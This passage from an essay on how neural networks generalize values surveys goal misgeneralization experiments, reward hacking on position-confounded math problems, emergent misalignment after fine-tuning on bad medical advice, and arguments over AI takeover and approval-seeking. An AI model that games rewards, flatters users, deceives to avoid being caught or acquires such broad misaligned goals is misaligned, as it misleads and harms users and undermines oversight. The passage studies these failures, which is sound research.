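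Today's language models can discuss wishes and mistakes fluently, which is some evidence for the optimistic view. But the labeled examples are another finite set of judgments about a value concept, here "what a person wants". Suppose the hospital labels refusals caused by panic as mistakes and refusals caused by a dislike of the dentist's music as preferences. A network could learn that a refusal is a mistake if the patient would later regret it, or it could learn that a refusal is a mistake if the staff consider it unwise. The two rules might agree on every dental patient and still disagree about someone who refuses a blood transfusion because of a lifelong religious belief.

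## Goal misgeneralization: experiments on which goal a network adopts

The hospital network that sorts refusals into mistakes and preferences is imaginary, but researchers have trained well over a thousand real networks on tasks where different goals earned the same reward, then put them in situations where those goals called for different actions. Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a network (usually called an agent) takes actions and receives a reward for some of them, and training adjusts its parameters to make the rewarded actions more likely. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training situations. This differs from a failure to act competently at all.

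### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments designed to show this failure, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated a wide variety of levels, but during training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward in every training level.

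Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the 59.13% rate doesn't show that the agent had partly learned the intended goal.

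When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests, and more random levels helped further. (In the crossover calculation, such levels are the cases that count against the shorter rule.) In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent could find coins anywhere, though it had never seen one in the left half of a level during training. The labels did not force this generalization, since "search the right-hand end for a coin" would have earned the same reward, so the inductive bias favored the goal the designers wanted.

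Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

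"Go to the right-hand end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall that ended every level. To find out which goal the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the network's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to that estimate. So the critic and the part of the network that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, though they were trained together on the same levels.

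### How to tell that an agent has a goal

All of this assumes that we can read an agent's goal from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues make the assumption explicit by comparing two kinds of explanation for an agent's path, written τ. The first kind treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the second treats it as a device d that just follows a fixed set of responses:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

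p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation but p_agent is larger than p_device.

They tried this on a small grid. One simulated agent reliably went to the square where the goal used to be. The negative natural logarithm of its path's probability was 14.1 if it had a goal and 30 if it was a device, so the path was about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation. Another agent had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Its figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favor the device explanation.

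The term p(τ | R) describes how an agent with a given goal would behave, and Langosco and colleagues assume that it would mostly act in ways that serve the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind about the planner is unavoidable. Without it, a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level could still have the coin as its goal, but have a planner that fails when the coin is in view. The assumption does little harm in a video game, because the designers care only about where the agent goes.

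### Color, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It seems to have preferred color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They first noticed that the original set-up showed the agent a shrunken version of the maze, in which the lines vanished about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. After they fixed this flaw, most of their agents still chose the gem over a red line.

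When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The researchers attribute this to images being stored as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that used the red channel could easily see the yellow gem but not the green line. Which channel an agent relied on was arbitrary, since both worked equally well in training.

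The 100 agents in each comparison differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trains on. In a separate batch of 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it.

These findings support the qualification to premise 2 that the bias makes some rules more likely than others, but chance determines which one a particular network learns. They also show how easily people can misdescribe a bias. "Prefers color to shape" was a reasonable summary of the first experiment, but the agents were using a feature that human eyes can't separate out.

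### How training history shapes a preference

Companies train their language models in several stages, with different data and rewards at each. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training on a sequence of goals affects what an agent pursues afterwards. Their agents moved around small mazes, which they saw as images. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, so shorter routes scored higher.

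The goal was one of 12 objects: a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then took copies of each agent and trained them further on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in the main analysis. (They left out blue as a second goal because red and blue each fill one color channel, so the results should mirror those for red.)

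To measure each agent's preferences, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new color, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes for every pair.

Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score s for each agent and supposing that

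P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If an agent preferred object A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores would fit its choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it favored in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This accuracy measures how consistent the agents' preferences were. Predicting those preferences from an agent's training is a separate and harder problem. The figure is an average over almost 300 agents, including 190 that Brown and Young trained for the second half of the study, when they added worthless "distractor" objects to many of the mazes.

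Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the color of the maze walls, the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mostly chose crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly chose red things.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for either. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature hindered the agent from learning to value new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

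### A model with ten hidden quantities

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w. They describe an object by a list φ, which has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers, the same for every agent, that describes how strongly each feature affects learning. Training on a goal raises its value until v reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. Brown and Young prove that, when the maze contains no distractor, this changes w from its old value w₀ to

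w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The expression in round brackets is the gap between the goal's current value and the target. The rest of the formula divides that gap among the features, with more going to the salient ones. A goal that the agent already values highly leaves a small gap, so the agent learns little.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces the patterns. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, which gives a target of 1.43. The fitted salience is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Suppose that all values start at zero and that training on one feature does not change the values of others (the full model makes neither assumption). Training on a red cross then raises the value of red to 0.48, which is 4.5/13.4 of the target, and the value of the cross to the remaining 0.95.

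| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the third row, the agent starts the second stage already valuing red at 0.81, so a red cross is only 0.63 short of the target. A third of that goes to red and the cross gets 0.41, less than half of what it would have had without the first stage. The diamond's value stays at 0.63 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This simplified agent would slightly prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its most recent training rewarded it only for reaching crosses. If the order is reversed, as in the fourth row, it clearly prefers the cross.

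Something similar could happen at the hospital if its engineers first trained a network on routine forms, where the only question is whether the patient said yes, and later on cases where patients who consented both said yes and knew the facts. The network would already give "said yes" a high value after the first stage, so it would have little error left to reduce by learning to use "was informed". A network trained only on the second set might rely on both.

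The model predicted the favored object in 87.71% of pairs using only an agent's training history. Part of that accuracy comes from predicting how often an agent reaches neither object, and without those outcomes it falls to 79.03%. A version given only the last stage of training scored 71.69%, so the earlier stage also matters. The order of the stages matters less than the table might suggest, since a version given both goals but not their order scored 78.58%.

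All the agents used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and Brown and Young used only one random seed for each sequence. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, some of the differences between individual agents are probably due to chance, although patterns averaged over dozens of agents are more reliable. Persistent early goals are the most literal way a system's own preferences might enter its verdicts.

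### When the right answer is always A

Maze agents start with random parameters and no information about coins or lines, whereas language models are trained on text about almost everything before anyone gives them a goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They used 1,266 school math problems with four possible answers each and always put the correct answer at option A. The rewards were all accurate, but solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward.

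They then tested the models on problems with the answers in random order. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model made by Meta, fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. The same questions and rewards led different models to different goals, as premise 2 predicts.

The models that chose A could often still do the math. Another language model, used as a judge, found that in 66% of cases the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's written reasoning supported the right answer but its final choice was wrong. A cruder check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put this at 19%. Even by the lower estimate, the model was sometimes competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

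The habit also spread to other subjects. On general-knowledge questions, a smaller Qwen2.5 model's rate of choosing A rose from roughly 25–33% to about 75%. Mishra and colleagues also asked the model to choose between a harmful option and honest work. It picked the harmful option 84% of the time when that was A and never when it was B. Someone who saw only the version where the harmful option was A could easily conclude that the model had acquired bad values.

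### From bad medical advice to bad behavior in general

"Choose A" is too crude a rule to be mistaken for a value, but researchers have also found models generalizing in ways that look like a change of character. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from a narrow field also gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts surveyed failed to predict the result.

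Examples of bad medical advice fit at least two rules, "give bad medical advice" and "give bad answers to everything". In the group's early runs, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 such examples gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Adding separating cases, here examples of good advice on other subjects, helped much less than moving the coin had. In the same early runs, the model still became broadly misaligned when five sixths of its examples were good advice. With more good advice than that, it learned neither kind of misalignment well. The general misalignment disappeared only when good examples outnumbered bad ones twelve to one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

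To get the narrow rule, the group had to penalize any change outside medicine. They added a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the fine-tuned model gives every possible answer the same probability as the original model did. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a difference, and in one version of the experiment the best narrow model used a λ of one million. With this penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

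So the network could represent the narrow rule. But when the group removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples, the model became broadly misaligned again. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, reaching a lower loss with a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, because random disturbances to its parameters did less damage.

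In the hospital case, the rival rules fit the records equally well, whereas here the broad solution had a slightly lower loss on the training data. Both rules produce bad medical advice, but the loss depends on the probability the model gives to each example, and rare failures can raise it considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow model must recognize a question as medical before it answers badly. It gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognizes the question, and 0.0001 in the 1% of cases where it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 9.21 = 0.196. A broad model that always gives the training answer a probability of 0.85 has a loss of only 0.163. This explanation is speculative, and models are usually very good at recognizing medical questions.

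Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the fine-tuning schedule to try to avoid the broad solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data at least as well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show an unsafe persona inside and outside the subject they were trained on. After a standard statistical transformation of the two rates, results from five models with many different training settings fall on roughly the same line. The slope was usually lower when researchers trained only the later layers, so the choice of which layers to train may affect how far an unsafe persona spreads beyond the training subject.

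### Old bird names

A training set can have broad effects without containing anything harmful. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described a model that took on the persona of someone in the 19th century after being fine-tuned on outdated names for birds. The data fit both "use old names for birds" and "it is the 19th century". As in the cheese experiment, the model applied an explanation of its training examples to quite different questions.

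*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several examples. In one, from a commercial product, Anthropic found that business-skills data it had used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, even though the data had looked like ordinary training material.

People are poor at foreseeing such effects. Ye and colleagues gave machine learning researchers examples from 64 data sets and asked them to predict a behavior that training would produce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. Ye and colleagues had deliberately looked for surprising data, so people would probably do better on a typical data set. But the result bears on premise 4, because an engineer who can't foresee the behavior a data set will produce hasn't chosen it in any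 useful sense. The language model's score suggests that engineers could foresee more with the help of such a model.

### Is emergent misalignment as strange as it looks?

Two papers from the summer of 2026 question the usual account of emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalization, and that its extent depends on how similar the new question is to the training data. They measured this similarity in the model before fine-tuning, using its activations, the long list of numbers a language model computes from each question. They averaged the activations for the training questions and calculated how far the activations for each of 822 test questions were from that average.

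Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. Models that had not been fine-tuned showed almost no such relationship.

The format of the data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This drop is hard to explain if the model simply infers from the examples that it is supposed to be evil, since the examples are equally bad in either format.

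Li and colleagues also tested whether all emergently misaligned models share the same direction of misalignment in their activations. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different data sets shared one, and that removing it reduced the bad behavior. Li and colleagues found that the directions were very similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but that neither was much like the direction in models trained on insecure code. In one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%.

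Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. On average, the instructed models were just as bad on questions far from the training data as on those close to it, so fine-tuning had not simply given the models an evil persona. However, the results varied a lot between instructed models.

None of this contradicts premise 2. Quine thought that animals generalize using an inborn sense of which things are alike, and Li and colleagues have in effect measured the equivalent in a language model. The training examples do not determine which things the model treats as alike. In its activations, bad medical advice is close to bad financial advice and further from bad code, but a person who thought mainly about the intentions behind the advice might have grouped them differently. Li and colleagues have made the effect of the bias easier to predict, but the bias still determines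 how far the model generalizes what it learned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a more serious worry about the experiments themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, as expected. After just 40 examples of good advice, the misalignment seemed to disappear and not to return, even when they fine-tuned the model on bad advice again.

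The good answers in the original data were much longer than the bad ones, an unintended difference much like the weather in the tank photographs. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the bad advice could misalign the model again. The original result is therefore weak evidence that models recover easily.

The rate of misalignment is also hard to measure. Researchers usually have another language model score the answers, and count an answer as misaligned if its score falls below some threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when researchers apply a different judge or threshold to the same answers. Figures like 40% are therefore best used to compare models within one experiment. The reversion that Soligo and colleagues observed is stronger evidence, because they used the same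 measurements before and after removing the penalty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also says that the reason for such broad generalization remains contested.

### Deep values and surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models don't always generalize from the deepest pattern in their data, although emergent misalignment might suggest that they do. The paper gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values understanding their treatment, or that they like family doctors.

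The benchmark shows a language model up to 40 examples in which a user picks one AI product over another. The chosen product always combines a certain value, such as avoiding harm, with a certain surface feature, such as formal language. The rejected product combines a different value, such as justice, with informal language. Every test question swaps these pairings to separate a preference for the value from a preference for the surface feature. The model has to predict whether the user will choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language.

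The nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made no difference, as one would expect when every example shares the same two features. The larger version of a model did slightly worse than the smaller one in three of five comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and explicitly telling them to generalize by the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

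The last figure suggests that the models had trouble working out which value the examples expressed. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values were involved, the models could match those values to the options very accurately. Models followed tradition 51% of the time, much more often than they followed most other values.

The results warrant caution, partly because the models date from April 2025 or earlier and today's are far more capable. The examples also appeared only in the prompt and did not change the models' parameters, so the benchmark measures a bias produced by earlier training. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe it in much the same way, and leave open whether fine-tuning would give a different result.

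The benchmark's scoring also relies on a judgment that people care more about the value than about the style. A score of 100% would be ideal only if that were always true, but a user who always chose formal products that avoid harm may have cared most about formality. The judgment is usually fair for medicine, but perhaps not for music. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and say that comparisons between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

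The benchmark and the emergent misalignment results together make it hard to describe the bias of language models as a preference for either broad or shallow rules. Models trained on bad medical advice generalized far beyond the data, while models predicting a user's choices relied on surface features. In both cases, the models may have used whichever feature was easiest for them to pick out. A general tendency to give bad advice may be easy for a model to represent, while "this user puts avoiding harm above justice" is harder to infer from 40 descriptions of software.

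### From coins to consent

In the hospital's records, saying yes, being informed and approving on reflection always occur together, just as the coin and the right-hand wall did in the CoinRun levels, so a network that relies on any one of them will do perfectly in training. The experiments show that real networks settle on one feature in such cases, often one the designers didn't intend. This supports premises 2 and 3.

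The main difference is that Langosco and colleagues had decided beforehand that the coin was what counted. They could therefore calculate the agent's reward in the new situation, which has to be low to meet their definition of goal misgeneralization. The hospital has made no such decision about the unconscious patient. If the network classifies this patient as having consented, there is no score to show that it is wrong, and if the concept of consent is partly indeterminate, it may not be wrong. Strictly speaking, a network can misgeneralize the concept only in cases where people had some intention about how it should apply.

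The goals in the mazes are also simpler than human values. Brown and Young's model adds up how much an agent likes each of an object's features, so an agent's liking for a red cross is about the sum of its liking for red things and its liking for crosses. They warn that this may fail for goals with a more complex structure, and respecting consent seems to be one. A surgeon's lie can make a patient's consent count for nothing, rather than just subtracting something from it.

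However, a maze agent learns only from pixels and rewards, while a language model has been trained on text that includes many arguments about consent. Those arguments might help it find the rule that people meant, and no CoinRun agent has that help. The experiments with language models show only that such knowledge affects which rule a model adopts. In the model trained on medical advice, extensive prior knowledge of bad behavior seems to have made what it learned generalize more broadly.

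The remedies also differ. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin in one level out of fifty, or train on the levels where the agent's regret was greatest, and the game would compute the rewards automatically. The hospital can add unconscious patients to its records just as easily, but a member of staff must then decide which box to tick.

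## Whether networks tend toward the extension people intend

If networks usually learned the rule the staff intended, it would hardly matter that the staff had never labeled an unconscious patient. Premise 3 is only that simplicity does not guarantee the intended extension. An opponent could accept this and reply that real networks' bias favors intended rules so often that underdetermination does no harm in practice, just as the grue problem does not hinder gemologists in their work.

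### The pessimistic case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would pursue goals nobody intended. Training rewards what a system does, and many inner structures could produce the same behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of these structures would lead to unwanted behavior in new circumstances, and that two training runs might even give different results.

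Yudkowsky and Soares's essay *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares training with natural selection. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct because ancestors that did so survived the winter. A squirrel that wanted descendants and planned for the winter would also have hoarded nuts, but it would have needed a much more sophisticated brain, so evolution produced the instinct instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to strengthen whatever most easily improves behavior right away. They think this is probably part of why language models flatter users, including some who are losing touch with reality.

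They add that a system without such instincts would still be trained on ambiguous data. "Do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" fit the training examples equally well, which is an instance of premise 1.

The comparison with squirrels can hold even if training is not chaotic. If a network usually learns the easiest rule, anyone who knows which rule is easiest can usually predict the result. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that theory had predicted for decades that AIs would learn to seek approval.

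### Davis's reply

In an online discussion of the book, Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI and reasoning, criticized the argument from the number of possible structures. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues had illustrated that argument with a drawing in which a few lines stood for the tests a system must pass. Several black shapes met the lines in the right places but had little else in common, and only one was the shape the developers wanted.

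Davis agreed that superintelligence is dangerous but objected that the drawing leaves out how likely each shape is. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and networks are biased toward simple functions, so even if a huge number of networks pass the tests, the number of likely rules may be much smaller. To conclude that training will probably produce an unintended rule, someone has to show that unintended rules have most of the probability, not just that they make up most of the possible rules.

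Davis also argued that deep learning is more regular than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Researchers have found paths of low loss between the results of separate training runs, and networks trained separately seem to represent their data in similar ways. The success of constitutional AI, in which one language model rates another's answers in place of human raters, would be puzzling if nobody could predict how networks generalize. Training on human text also gives a model human concepts that nobody could have written out as rules.

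Davis did not conclude from any of this that networks learn what people intend. Davis thinks the hard part is knowing which data would imply the behavior we want. Another participant replied that a rule can be simple and still look strange to people if it follows a regularity in the data that they haven't noticed. Davis gave the example of image classifiers, which often rely on patterns that do predict the labels but that people find meaningless.

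### Predictable, uniform or intended

The dispute runs together three claims about the extension a network applies:

- It is *predictable* if someone who knows the data and the training method can tell in advance which extension it will be.
- It is *uniform* if networks trained separately for the same purpose apply the same one.
- It is *intended* if it is the one people meant.

Suppose that 500 hospitals train networks on records like those in the consent example, and that every network learns the "said yes" rule. The engineers expected this because they know that networks tend to learn the easiest feature. The result is predictable and uniform, but every network classifies the misled patient as having consented, which the staff would reject as soon as they thought about it. The uniformity also makes the mistake harder to find, because comparing the networks' outputs would not reveal it.

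The choice of extension can be predictable even when it varies between systems. In the hospital's linear model, changing the scale on which the form recorded the patient's knowledge changed the rule. Anyone could have calculated the result beforehand, but hospitals with different forms would get different rules. Conversely, emergent misalignment appeared in many models even though experts had failed to predict it.

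If networks always arrived at the intended extension, and people intended only one, the choice would have to be uniform. Evidence that training runs disagree therefore counts against any general tendency toward intended rules. Evidence that they agree gives much weaker support, because they could all have made the same mistake. (Where people intended no single extension, the third claim does not apply.)

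### Do separate training runs learn the same rule?

We can think of a network's parameters as a location and its loss as the height of the ground there. Training moves downhill from a random starting point. If two runs ended in separate valleys with a high ridge between them, we might suspect they had learned quite different things.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for low-loss paths between image classifiers trained from different random starting points. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between each pair and adjusted it to avoid regions of high loss. The straight line between two networks crossed such a region, but loss stayed almost constant along the adjusted path, on both training and test images. The error rate on test images rose slightly along the path.

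This result does not show that the networks had learned the same rule. The sets of test images that two of these networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) emphasizes that the networks along such a path make different predictions. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports a case where training loss stayed low along the path while test loss rose.

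The hospital's linear model, in which any three weights that add up to 1 fit the records, shows how a flat path can join rival rules. Start with the "said yes" rule, whose weights are 1, 0 and 0, and move weight gradually to the last feature, so that the weights become 1 − t, 0 and t. When t reaches 1, the model follows the "would approve on reflection" rule. Every past patient still gets a total of exactly 1 or −1, so the loss is zero all the way. But the totals for the two new patients change:

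unconscious patient: −(1 − t) + t = 2t − 1

misled patient: (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t

Both verdicts flip when t passes one half. The path is perfectly straight and flat, and its ends disagree about both patients.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found the same thing in real networks. They added a small box to photographs, in a position that indicated the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes relied on the pictured object. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight paths did not, even after the researchers had matched up equivalent units. Because the two kinds were trained on different images, this experiment does not show that training runs on the same data disagree. Lubana and colleagues say that networks trained on the same data often have similar biases, which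 supports Davis.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends work on these paths to generative models, but still defines a successful path by low loss on a given data set. This definition does not specify how the networks handle separating cases.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence against uniformity. Its classifiers all began as the same language model, BERT, and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the final layer's starting parameters. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words may conclude that it does.

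The classifiers fell into groups that used different strategies. One group treated sentences much like unordered collections of words, and another relied on grammatical structure. Loss stayed low along a straight line between the weights of two classifiers in the same group, but rose along a line between groups. Longer training did not reliably bring the groups together. On a paraphrase task, some borderline classifiers changed groups, while those near the center of a group became more settled in it. BERT is very small by today's standards, and larger models may be more consistent. But BERT had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and its copies still generalized differently.

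The evidence on shared representations has a similar limitation. A network's activations for the same input differ between training runs, but Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, found that the angles between the activations for different inputs stay nearly the same. They therefore described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, which let them join part of one network to part of another without further training.

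They also compared two sets of English word representations that other researchers had trained on different text. They described each of about 20,000 words by its similarity to 300 reference words. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. But the lists of a word's ten nearest neighbors had an average overlap score of only 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, where 1 means identical lists. These scores correspond to five or six shared neighbors out of ten.

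Two networks whose representations match perfectly could still extend a value differently. Both could represent "said yes", "was informed" and "would approve on reflection" in the same way, but one could base its verdict on "said yes" and the other on "would approve on reflection".

Evidence that researchers can predict which goal a network will learn is mixed. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, on the blog Cold Takes, propose that researchers forecast which of several goals a model will most naturally learn through gradient descent, then train the model and check. Brown and Young later did something close to this in their mazes, predicting most of the agents' choices from training history alone. But those agents chose only between colors and shapes, and nobody has had comparable success with values such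 as consent.

### What human text supplies

Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the book's argument shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, extends Davis's point about human concepts. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to maximize their genetic fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" from its initial training on text, before anyone rewards it for being honest. Carlsmith argues that concepts available so early are more likely to shape what the model ends up pursuing.

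The maze experiments make this somewhat plausible, since the agents' early goals persisted through later training. But those agents were rewarded for reaching their early goals, while a language model's initial training teaches it only to predict text about honesty.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, understands honesty very well. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that after its initial training, a model can imitate many kinds of badly behaved characters, and could do so even if it had memorized its developer's statement of values. The essay also argues that later training can connect the concepts a model understands to its behavior, as when developers train it to respond well to people in distress.

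In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human data makes a system more likely to care about the things people care about, but they think it doesn't help much. They compare the system to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still fail. Here they assume what they need to show, because the monkeys have no bias toward English, while a network trained on human text is strongly biased toward human concepts. Their better argument, in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, is that learning to predict many different people is not the same as becoming like one of them.

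Unintended rules often use human concepts too. All three rules for consent appear in human writing, as do flattery, loopholes and getting away with things. Early access to human concepts makes gronsent less likely, but it doesn't favor "said yes and was informed" over "said yes".

In the hospital example, though, the objection to premise 3 is strong. Writers on medical ethics have discussed deceived and unconscious patients at length, so a modern language model asked about either would probably give the conventional answer. Fine-tuning on the hospital's records could still teach it a shortcut, just as fine-tuning taught models that could solve math problems to choose option A. The model would then be able to explain informed consent but would not use the concept when filling in the form.

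In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that good answers about strange cases are strong evidence that a network extends values as people intend. Byrnes points out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even a bizarre scenario may resemble something in the training data. Byrnes also thinks people overestimate how well words like "flourishing" extend to new cases. When people ask themselves whether some new way of life counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so the answer seems right to them. A machine without those reactions has only the associations it has learned. A commenter replied that models such as Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral ideas absorbed from text and later training.

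Carlsmith thinks people should learn from good behavior in unfamiliar situations as well as from bad. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if carefully constructed images fool it. Similarly, a system with rather alien motives can be safe if it rejects harmful actions in the situations it encounters. In the hospital example, a mistaken rule does no harm if it errs only about patients who never arrive, but misled patients do arrive. Carlsmith also still regards it as extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems more intelligent than people.

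### Honesty, or not getting caught

Byrnes offers two rules, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". They are a better test of the objection than consent is, because almost everyone agrees which rule developers want. The table shows what each rule implies about a penalty in training.

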